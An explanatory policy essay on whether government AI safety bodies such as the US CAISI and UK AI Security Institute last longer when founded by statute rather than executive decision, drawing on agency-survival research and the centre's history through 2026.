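# Statute or executive decision: how the legal basis of government AI safety bodies affects whether they last

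## What a legal basis is, and what it means for a body to last

An AI safety body is a government organisation that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks or supervises the companies that build them. The first appeared in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Canada and South Korea each had one. In all six cases, a minister, a department or, in the EU, the European Commission created the body by executive decision, without needing a legislature to pass a law first.

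The executive can usually rename, shrink, move or close a body it created by its own decision. Some legislators therefore want to write these bodies into law, a step known as codification. When Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, announced a bill to codify the US body, he called it "unhealthy" for each new administration to start its own agency and said he wanted something with a long-term mission, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Whether a statute can provide that continuity depends on what is meant to last: the organisation, its task, its money, its powers or its place in government.

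### The six bodies

The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses a third name, but CAISI is still the familiar name. The centre evaluates AI systems for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, compares American systems with those of foreign rivals, and works with developers under voluntary agreements.

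Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests the most advanced models and researches how to make them safer. It now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It is within the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (Munch, 2024, *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*). The Office helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

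Japan, Canada and South Korea each set up an AI safety institute during 2024. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists all three among the institutes modelled on the British one. All three do research and evaluation, and none licenses or punishes companies.

| Body | Created | Creating act | Host agency | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Announced 1 November 2023 | Decision of the Department of Commerce, at the president's direction | NIST | None; voluntary agreements |
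| AISI (UK) | November 2023 | Ministerial decision, set out in a paper to Parliament | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; Cabinet Office since July 2026 | None; voluntary access |
| EU AI Office | Decision of 24 January 2024, in force 21 February 2024 | Commission decision | Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology | Carries out the Commission's powers under the AI Act |
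| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Ministerial decision | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Government decision | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None |

The six bodies began in similar ways but differ mainly in their powers. Only the EU AI Office exercises binding powers over companies, which come from the AI Act rather than from the decision that founded the Office.

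### Kinds of legal basis, from weakest to strongest

A legal basis is the legal act or power under which a body exists, operates and spends money. A useful way to rank legal bases is by whose agreement a government needs to undo them.

A decision by a minister or the head of a department is the weakest legal basis, because the next holder of the post can reverse it alone. AISI is the clearest example. In November 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to Parliament, which did not vote on it. The paper turned an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into the institute with immediate effect. Donelan's department described the institute as "established for the long-term", but this was a statement of intent that did not bind later ministers. When the Prime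 Minister moved AISI to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, a short passage in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet was enough to announce the move.

An executive order, which is a written instruction from the US president to the executive branch, has somewhat more weight because a department head cannot cancel it, though a later president can. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), created a White House AI Council to coordinate the AI work of federal agencies. The order listed 28 senior officials as members, including the secretaries of state, defence and commerce, and made the president's deputy chief of staff for policy the chair. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the council's legal basis. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial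 Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, now marks the order as defunct.

Executive orders also have limits while they are in force, because only Congress can amend a statute. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order defines "super intelligence" as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. Trump could change the term every agency uses, but the statutory definition stayed the same. CAISI's name was not set by statute, and it changed within weeks.

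CAISI illustrates the next kind of legal basis: a unit that has no statute of its own but sits inside an agency with an organic statute, a law that establishes an agency and lists its functions. The Commerce Department announced the unit in a press release, *At the Direction of President Biden*, which Digital Policy Alert's *Announced establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (USAISI)* dates to 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. According to a later notice, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the institute existed to support the responsibilities that the order gave the department. Yet the institute did not need the order to operate. NIST's authority to work on AI remained after the order was revoked because it comes from Congress, which added a section on the subject to the US Code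 through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to the notes reprinted by CustomsMobile.

This protection covers the work but not the unit. A Commerce Secretary could legally disperse CAISI's staff among NIST's other laboratories, and NIST could go on evaluating AI systems. A place inside a statutory agency therefore protects the unit itself little more than a minister's decision would. Its advantage is that a successor who wants to continue the work needs no new permission.

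When a law names a body, the executive can no longer openly abolish it on its own. The 2020 act names the National AI Initiative Office, which AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* describes as part of the federal structure for coordinating AI policy, so a president needs Congress to remove the office from the law. The strength of this protection depends on the verb. A minister who "shall" maintain an office cannot lawfully close it, whereas "may" gives the minister little more than permission to maintain one. Naming an office in law also does not determine how many people work there or whether they do anything of consequence.

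A law that gives the body duties and powers is stronger still. A duty is something the body must do, and a court or parliament can hold it to that. A power lets the body impose something on others, for example by demanding a document or issuing a fine. The EU AI Office comes closest among the six, although its position rests on two legal acts. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the organisation. That decision took effect on 21 February, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act, according to Steptoe's *The EU AI Office is established*. The AI Act then gave the Commission powers to request information from the makers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate those models and fine the makers, and the Office does this work on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can reorganise the Office,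 but it cannot repeal the AI Act by itself.

The top of the scale is a separate legal person with protected leadership. Such a body can sign contracts, employ staff and go to court in its own name, and the government cannot dismiss its head at will. None of the six AI safety bodies has this status, but the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, does. A 2011 act makes it a legal person distinct from the finance ministry, and the finance minister needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair.

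Moving up this scale is a form of entrenchment, which means that changing an arrangement takes more than an ordinary decision by the government of the day. How much more depends on the country. In the United States, a repeal must normally pass both houses of Congress, in practice with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and then be signed by the president, so a determined minority can block it. A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal an act within a year or two. In the EU, the Commission must propose the change, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments must accept it. The same clause would therefore protect a body less in the UK than in the US or the EU.

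### The five parts of durability

Durability here means how far a body keeps five things when leaders change: its existence as a recognisable organisation; its task, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities; its budget, and the staff and computing that the budget buys; its powers, meaning what it can lawfully require of others; and its place in government, meaning the department that houses it and the person its head reports to.

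These do not always go together, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a minister founds an Office for Model Testing inside the science ministry, with 100 staff and a budget of 30 million a year. Companies lend it their unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Parliament later passes an act that requires only that the office exist and publish a yearly report on the dangers of advanced AI. A new government dislikes the office but lacks the votes to repeal the act. It cuts the budget to 2 million, moves the six remaining staff to the trade ministry, and lets the agreements with companies expire. The six still publish the yearly report, but it is thin and based on newspaper articles.

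The office still exists and still performs the task the act gives it. The government has broken no law, but the office has lost its funding and its old place in government. It has also stopped testing models, because its access to them depended on goodwill and the act gave it no power to require access.

Suppose instead that Parliament never passed the act. The new minister closes the office and moves its staff, budget and agreements to a national laboratory, which continues the same tests. The organisation no longer exists, but its task and money survive. Anyone who wants somebody in government to test dangerous models should prefer this outcome to the first, even though only the body with the statute lasted as an organisation.

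A statute protects only what its wording covers. A clause that names a body protects its existence, and one that lists its functions protects its task, at least formally. The statute must grant powers in separate clauses, with penalties for companies that refuse to comply. The body's place in government is secure only if the law specifies its host agency or whom it reports to. Funding is the hardest to protect because most legislatures set it each year.

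CAISI showed the same separation in late 2026. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its formal place had not changed, since it remained a unit of NIST. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute its findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. So a change of place can weaken one part of a body's durability, such as its ability to keep doing its task, while strengthening another.

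### Authorisation and appropriation

In the United States, funding a government programme involves two kinds of law. An authorisation permits the programme and may state how much Congress can spend on it, but it provides no money. An appropriation makes public money available, usually for one year. Different committees of Congress write the two laws, often in different months and with different priorities.

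An act might authorise a federal testing centre at 50 million dollars a year for five years, but the centre would have nothing to spend on the day the president signed it. The US Constitution forbids any payment from the Treasury without an appropriation. The committees that draft appropriations can use the authorised figure as a guide to what Congress once thought reasonable, but they may offer the full 50 million, a fifth of it or none.

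A president can use an executive order to tell a department to start a programme, but the department must pay for it with money that Congress has already provided for a purpose that covers it. Biden's 2023 order on AI ended with the standard condition that agencies carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations".

The opposite arrangement, an appropriation without an authorisation written for the programme, is lawful as long as the agency has some general authority for the work. CAISI, for example, has no statute of its own and operates under NIST's existing functions, with an allocation of 10 million dollars a year, according to the report carried by ABC News. The weakness of this arrangement is that the funding must be renewed every year. If the next appropriation leaves the centre out, and NIST does not pay for it from other funds, the work stops without anyone having voted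 to abolish it. House of Representatives rules also allow a member to object to money for a purpose that no law authorises, although the House often waives these rules. In practice, a US programme that is meant to last therefore needs both an authorisation, which establishes that Congress wants the programme and defines its purpose, and an appropriation to pay for it.

British ministers have more freedom, because Parliament votes money to whole departments and ministers divide most of it among their programmes. In its 2023 paper, the UK government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute showed that it still needed that much public money. A later government could withdraw that promise without legislation, because it was a statement of policy. Even so, the Associated Press put CAISI's 10 million dollars at about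 one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, although neither body has a statute of its own.

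## The argument that a statute makes a body last, and the evidence from other agencies

The case for writing an AI safety body into law is mainly about one part of durability, the body's existence. It rests on four premises:

1. What one executive act creates, another can cheaply undo. This is true only if a successor has the legal power to reverse the act, and if doing so costs little money, time and political trouble.
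2. What a statute creates, only another statute can undo. This is true only if the executive can neither close the body openly nor empty it while leaving its name on the door, and if somebody can enforce the law when the executive tries.
3. Passing that second statute is hard. This is true only if the body's opponents usually lack the votes, or would rather spend their time in the legislature on something else.
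4. Abolition is the main danger the body faces. This is true only if a new task, a smaller budget or a new host agency is rarer than closure, or does less harm.

If all four are true, a body with a statute should last longer than a similar body without one. Political scientists have tested much of this reasoning on ordinary agencies, most of them American, and their results partly support it.

### How often presidents undo executive acts

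In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Each of the next three presidents reversed his predecessor's order with a single order of his own. Bill Clinton did so in February 1993, George W. Bush in February 2001, and Barack Obama in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*.

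However, Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, examined nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that presidents had never revoked about three-quarters of them. The manuscript *Between Two Fires*, which covers 1949 to 2013 and also counts smaller changes, found that presidents later altered half of all orders, revoking 31% and amending 21%. An order can also remain in force only because no one has bothered to revoke it. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, most of them long obsolete.

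Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, to the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found that how long an order lasts depends on both its own features and the political climate in later years. Lowande and Poznansky repeated and extended her work, and put the average chance of revocation during the next presidential term at 11%. A next president from the other party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points. These figures cover presidential orders, not the kind of decisions by department heads that created the US and UK institutes.

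Lowande and Poznansky also explain that some orders are hard to undo because they have already moved, sold or reassigned government property or staff, which leaves less for a successor to reverse. Presidents revoked 21% of such orders, compared with 30% of other orders. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles that the military had passed to local police. Donald Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the police had already returned the vehicles, and the military used those from Michigan for target practice.

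A new organisation can build the same kind of resistance. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, by executive order after Republicans in Congress had rejected the idea. By the time Congress moved to give it a statute, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries (Howell and Lewis 2002, *Agencies by Presidential Design*). Closing it would have meant a fight with the groups that had grown up around it. The first premise is therefore legally correct, but it overstates how easy it is to close a body created this way. AI safety bodies are probably among the easier ones to close, because they have few staff, no large public that depends on their services, and voluntary agreements that either side can let lapse.

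### Why legislators protect agencies from their successors

The theory behind the statutory route draws on the political scientist Terry Moe, who argued in 1989 that a coalition in power knows it may soon be voted out, a condition known as political uncertainty. Interest groups value a policy less if they expect the next government to cancel it, so the coalition writes protections into the agency's design, such as detailed statutory duties, fixed terms for the agency's leaders, or a limit on how many board seats one party may hold. De Figueiredo studied the same fear of losing office in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002).

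David Lewis developed this line of work in a 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, and in several articles. He argues that Congress insulates an agency mainly when it expects to disagree with the current president or a later one. As a senator in the late 1930s, Harry Truman favoured insulation for waterway regulation, and wanted an independent commission to do it rather than a cabinet department, because "Transportation should be no political football." But as president in the mid-1940s, he complained that transport policy had become fragmented and came to favour a single department under his own control.

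*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) points out a gap in Moe's theory. Legislators protect an agency because they fear losing the next election, but an opposing majority that wins it can repeal the protection. The third premise largely fills this gap in the United States, where a repeal has to clear many hurdles, but does so much less well in a parliamentary system with two main parties. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that governments in such systems protect policies by other means, such as delivering benefits early, spreading them widely and helping the beneficiaries to organise.

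Lewis also argues that insulated agencies last longer because Congress has less reason to abolish them. A president can steer an ordinary agency far from what the typical member of Congress wants, and a new president can steer it the other way. An insulated agency changes course less, so it stays closer to the views of Congress. To separate this effect from the difficulty of repeal, Lewis looked at fixed terms and party-balance rules, which do little to make an agency harder to close, and found that agencies with these features still tended to last longer. The evidence is indirect, because Lewis had no measure of each agency's policies and had to assume that insulated agencies stayed closer to Congress.

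If Lewis is right, a clause that only names a body provides just part of the benefit of a statute. A centre whose director answers to the Commerce Secretary will tend to follow the president's priorities whether or not a law mentions the centre, and Congress may come to like it less as a result.

### What the survival studies found

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the best-known early count, compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. About 15% of the 1923 agencies (27) had ended by 1973, and Kaufman found no difference in survival between statutory agencies and those created by the executive. His method overstated how well agencies survive because it missed those that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, including many short-lived ones.

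Later researchers followed each agency year by year and estimated its hazard rate. This is the chance that a body ends during a given period if it has survived to the start of that period. With yearly data:

hazard in year t = bodies that end in year t ÷ bodies still open at the start of year t

Suppose that 100 testing offices open and eight close in the first year. The hazard, meaning the share of open offices that close in a year, is 8%. The second year's calculation starts from the 92 that remain. If the hazard h stays constant, the share still open after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. At 8% a year, 43 of the 100 offices would still be open after ten years and eight after thirty. At 4% a year, 66 would be open after ten years and 29 after thirty. Halving the hazard therefore leaves about one and a half times as many offices open after ten years and more than three times as many after thirty.

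*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) used this approach on 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 (59%) had ended by 1997. Its Cox proportional hazards model estimates how much each factor multiplies an agency's risk of ending, whatever the agency's age. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by the executive, which contradicts Kaufman.

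Changes of power mattered at least as much. The hazard was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created, and it roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House. Together, these estimates imply that a statutory agency facing an opposing president whose party also controls Congress is at about 60% more risk than an executive-created agency under a friendly president and a divided government. The US centre has faced both conditions since January 2025, with Republicans controlling the White House and both houses of Congress, and it still exists without a statute.

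In his 2004 article, Lewis expressed the advantage as chances of survival, using 423 agencies from the same period. A statute added 10 to 15 percentage points to an agency's chance of lasting fifteen years, and 20 to 30 points to its chance of lasting fifty. Some other protections were associated with larger differences. Agencies that could bypass normal review by the president's budget office had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20% for the rest. Agencies with party-balance rules were more than twice as likely as others to last that long. Many agencies had several of these features, so it is hard to tell exactly how much each one contributed.

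Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, refined the comparison by dropping agencies with an explicitly temporary purpose, which left 398, of which 227 had ended. They also split executive creation into executive orders, orders by department heads, and reorganisation plans. Presidents could use reorganisation plans for much of the period until 1983, and a plan took effect unless Congress objected within a set time. The table shows the hazards implied by their model alongside Howell and Lewis's figures for 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995.

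| How the agency began | Number of agencies | Share with their own budget line | Average life in years | Hazard compared with executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 70.8% | 17.6 | 0.35 |
| Reorganisation plan | 30 | 86.7% | 18.6 | 0.43 |
| Department head's order | 172 | 48.5% | 12.1 | 0.68 |
| President's executive order | 43 | 41.9% | 8.8 | 1.00 |

The average lifespans in every row are too short, because they count agencies that were still open only up to the end of the data. The hazards correct for this. For AI safety bodies, the most useful comparison is between agencies created by statute and those created by a department head's order, and again the statutory agencies faced about half the hazard. The legal barrier to closing a statutory agency may be higher now than it was for much of the period in the data. Until 1983 a president could often close one through a reorganisation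 plan, without a new law, so the second premise was only partly true then.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, peaks at around five years on their simplest estimate and as late as twelve on another, and then declines. They attribute this to politicians waiting for evidence before they act, because visible failures are rare and closing an agency is expensive. The American and British institutes turned three in November 2026, so if they follow this pattern, their riskiest years may still be to come.

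In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues applied survival models to UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies run services at some distance from ministers but remain inside a department. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat less likely to be closed. Few of the agencies had a statute of their own, so the study cannot show whether one would have helped them last.

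### Whether the statute causes the difference

Agencies that get a statute may differ from the others before the law passes. Suppose there are 100 new agencies, 50 with wide support and 50 with little, and that 80% of the well-supported agencies and 40% of the others last ten years, whatever their legal basis. The legislature gives statutes to 40 of the well-supported agencies and ten of the others. After ten years, 36 of the 50 statutory agencies are still open (72%), compared with 24 of the 50 without a statute (48%). A researcher would see a 24-point gap that came entirely from the difference in support, not from the statutes.

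The American data probably reflect some of this selection. Statutory agencies were larger from the start. Among agencies with their own budget line, those created by statute had an average first budget of 4.1 billion dollars at 1992 prices, about twice the average for those created by the executive. Howell and Lewis also argue that presidents create agencies that Congress will pay for but would not have enacted. Franklin Roosevelt set up the Fair Employment Practices Commission by executive order to fight racial discrimination in the defence industries, when Congress could pass no civil rights law. A bill to give it a statute and enforcement powers never left committee. An agency like this lacks a statute because it lacks support, and the lack of support itself puts the agency at risk.

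The survival studies deal with the problem by using statistical controls to compare agencies that are alike in other measured respects. In his 2004 article, Lewis controlled for whether an agency regulated, judged disputes or sold services, whether it had its own budget line, whether it was temporary, and whether different parties held Congress and the White House when it began. Statutory agencies still tended to last longer, including in other versions of the analysis that used the size of the majority, the distance between the president's views and those of the House, and the year of creation.

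These controls cover the political conditions when an agency was created, but not the support for that particular agency. Lewis acknowledged that the ideal measure would be how strongly the groups an agency serves support it, and that he had to use the agency's type of work instead. Carpenter and Lewis said they omitted interest-group support because tracking it over time could have required a separate observation for each of more than 6,500 agency-years.

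Selection can also work in the other direction. If Moe is right, legislators work hardest to protect the agencies they expect their successors to attack. Some statutory agencies would then have unusually determined opponents, and the studies would understate how much a statute protects them. The data cannot separate the two effects, but the gap in size and funding suggests that the first is larger. If so, the halved hazard overstates how much a statute protects an agency by itself.

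Feinstein (2019), who studied oversight hearings, found no apparent link between whether an agency was created by statute or executive order and how much attention Congress later paid to it. This casts doubt on Lewis's suggestion that statutory agencies gain natural defenders on the congressional committees that wrote their laws. Agencies whose leaders needed Senate confirmation did receive more attention. Attention is not the same as support, but a law that makes the director's post subject to confirmation may do more to keep Congress interested than one that only names the body.

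The studies also do not match the American debate, which is about codifying a body that already exists. They sort agencies by how they began, so the Peace Corps counts as an executive creation even though Congress later gave it a statute. They therefore do not measure how an agency's chances of survival change when it gains a statute in its third or fourth year.

### From ordinary agencies to small technical institutes

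Lewis took his agencies from the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government. He left out research institutions, such as the National Institute of Mental Health, and offices too small for the directory to list. He would probably have excluded a research unit inside NIST with $10 million a year on both grounds. An agency's function also matters, since regulatory agencies had about a 48% chance of lasting fifty years, against 25% for others. Of the six AI safety bodies, only the EU AI Office does regulatory work.

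A closer comparison comes from 1995, when a new Republican majority in Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with most of its functions. The National Biological Service stopped being a separate agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the third agency, the US Geological Survey, which survived intact. As Lewis notes, the federal government often closes agencies but rarely stops doing their work. For a small technical institute, having a larger agency willing to absorb its work may matter as much as its own legal basis.

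The studies also define termination narrowly. Lewis did not count an agency as terminated if it only changed its name or moved whole to another department. By that standard, the US centre survived its renaming in 2025 and AISI survived its move to the Cabinet Office in 2026. Carpenter and Lewis likewise left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective, partly because they considered such cases rare and partly because the cuts often came shortly before a formal closure.

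The fourth premise, that abolition is the main danger, is therefore an assumption of this research, not a finding. Two kinds of case count against it. Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by withdrawing its funding while leaving its founding law in place. Since 2025, the Trump administration has dismantled several statutory agencies without first getting Congress to repeal the laws that established them.

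## The US institute: created, renamed and given new tasks without a law

In June 2026 the US centre still lacked formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Two administrations have shaped it through orders, announcements and voluntary agreements. Its history is therefore a test of the first premise of the case for statute, that one executive act can easily undo what another created.

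### What Biden's order created

Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing safe AI systems and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The order also directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training very large models, including the results of their safety tests. Biden based this reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

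The order established the White House AI Council but did not mention an AI safety institute. The Commerce Department created the institute through its own announcement two days later, so the institute's existence did not depend on the order's text.

When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, the institute therefore kept its legal basis and survived. But the revocation ended Biden's instruction to collect reports from developers, so the government gave up a source of information that companies could not lawfully have withheld.

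Trump could still have closed the institute. Three days later he signed a second order, which told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Biden's order, according to the text reprinted in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. This was broad enough to include an institute set up at Biden's direction. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI, as far as the law allowed. A law naming the institute would have protected its existence from the review, because a department cannot rescind a statute. There was no such law, so the institute's survival depended on the new Commerce Secretary.

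### The change to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a departmental statement, with no new law, that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre stayed inside NIST, and the department called it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research, as MacKenzie noted in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

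Lutnick kept most of the institute's core work. The centre would still write guidelines for secure AI systems, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. He added the task of assessing rival countries' AI systems, including searching them for hidden backdoors, and asked the centre to help resist what he saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. His list did not include the 2023 task of developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content. He also limited the centre's leading role in testing to unclassified evaluations, and this limit became important a year later.

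Officials presented the removal of "safety" from the name as a turn towards innovation and standards, MeriTalk reported, but much of the work continued. In November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce, TRAINS, that brought in experts from agencies including the defence, energy and homeland security departments to test AI models for national security risks. The taskforce continued under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Obernolte, who wants to codify the centre, told a House hearing that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations.

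Legally, Lutnick could give the centre only tasks that fell within NIST's functions, and he could not give it power to make a company hand over a model. The centre therefore relied on agreements for access to models, and these expanded in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before and after release. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, NIST described the agreements as building on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

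A secretary could reverse this growth as easily as Lutnick allowed it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the same hearing that the centre should focus on standards, because that is what NIST does well. A secretary who shared this view could reassign the evaluators and let the agreements lapse while keeping the centre open under the same name.

### Executive Order 14409 and early access to models

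In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an order about such systems. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Department to the list of those to consult.

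*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that crosses a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to have their models assessed and give the government early access to covered models.

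The 30 days are counted back from the date a developer plans to share the model with "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get it first. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. During development, it could ask the government whether the model is likely to qualify. If the NSA's director decided that it did, the company could give the government access from 1 September and work with officials to choose the partners. A company that refused would break no law, because the order expressly says that this section must not be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

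The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, while designing the measurements and the framework. But the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, and none of the officials the director must consult on that decision are from Commerce. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and apply it.

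The order left CAISI's existing tasks in place, and CAISI could continue its unclassified evaluations under its own agreements. But the order gave the most consequential new work to security agencies. An executive order can therefore expand the government's role in testing AI while making the existing AI safety body less central to that testing.

The White House has kept the framework private, so it is unclear how far CAISI takes part. Officials announced on 3 August that they had finished it on time, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classified the measurement process but not the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers worried that rules drawn up with a few large companies would favour those companies.

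### Export controls and the charge of hidden licensing

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users.

The Commerce Department was using powers unrelated to CAISI. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which is separate from NIST, administers the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The bureau can send a company a confidential letter, known as an "is informed" notice, to tell it that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in particular countries and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging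 technology.

That essay also explains why the legal basis is doubtful. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable online receives only answers to prompts, not the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a method called distillation. Yet the rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the department's reading of the rules.

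Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, but the episode had already affected OpenAI. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration cleared a broad release in July.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing. Conner accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that a company that has watched the government force a competitor's model off the market will treat the next request as an order. An essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done* (2026), had already reached much the same conclusion in June.

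An article in Just Security pointed out, however, that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without a statute, that the June order invokes none, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. Both accounts can be right, because a company may comply with a request that no court would enforce. But the evidence for Conner's account is still thin, since it comes mainly from two companies in one month. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were punishing the company more than reacting to a dangerous model.

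In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework itself, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to AISI, which depends on voluntary access to American models.

During the export-control episode, the Commerce Department could force a model off the market because Congress had given it authority over exports. Its own AI testing centre, CAISI, could not even require a developer to answer a letter. The episode is a warning for anyone designing a statute, because a law that only named CAISI would have left both the department's authority and the centre's lack of it unchanged.

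### The autumn of 2026

The executive order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence" renamed CAISI but did not move its work to another body. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the leaders of the main AI companies signed a separate accord at the White House the same day.

The accord is a set of voluntary commitments by the companies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). It therefore cannot give CAISI any power over the signatories, although they can still use the centre for tests. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

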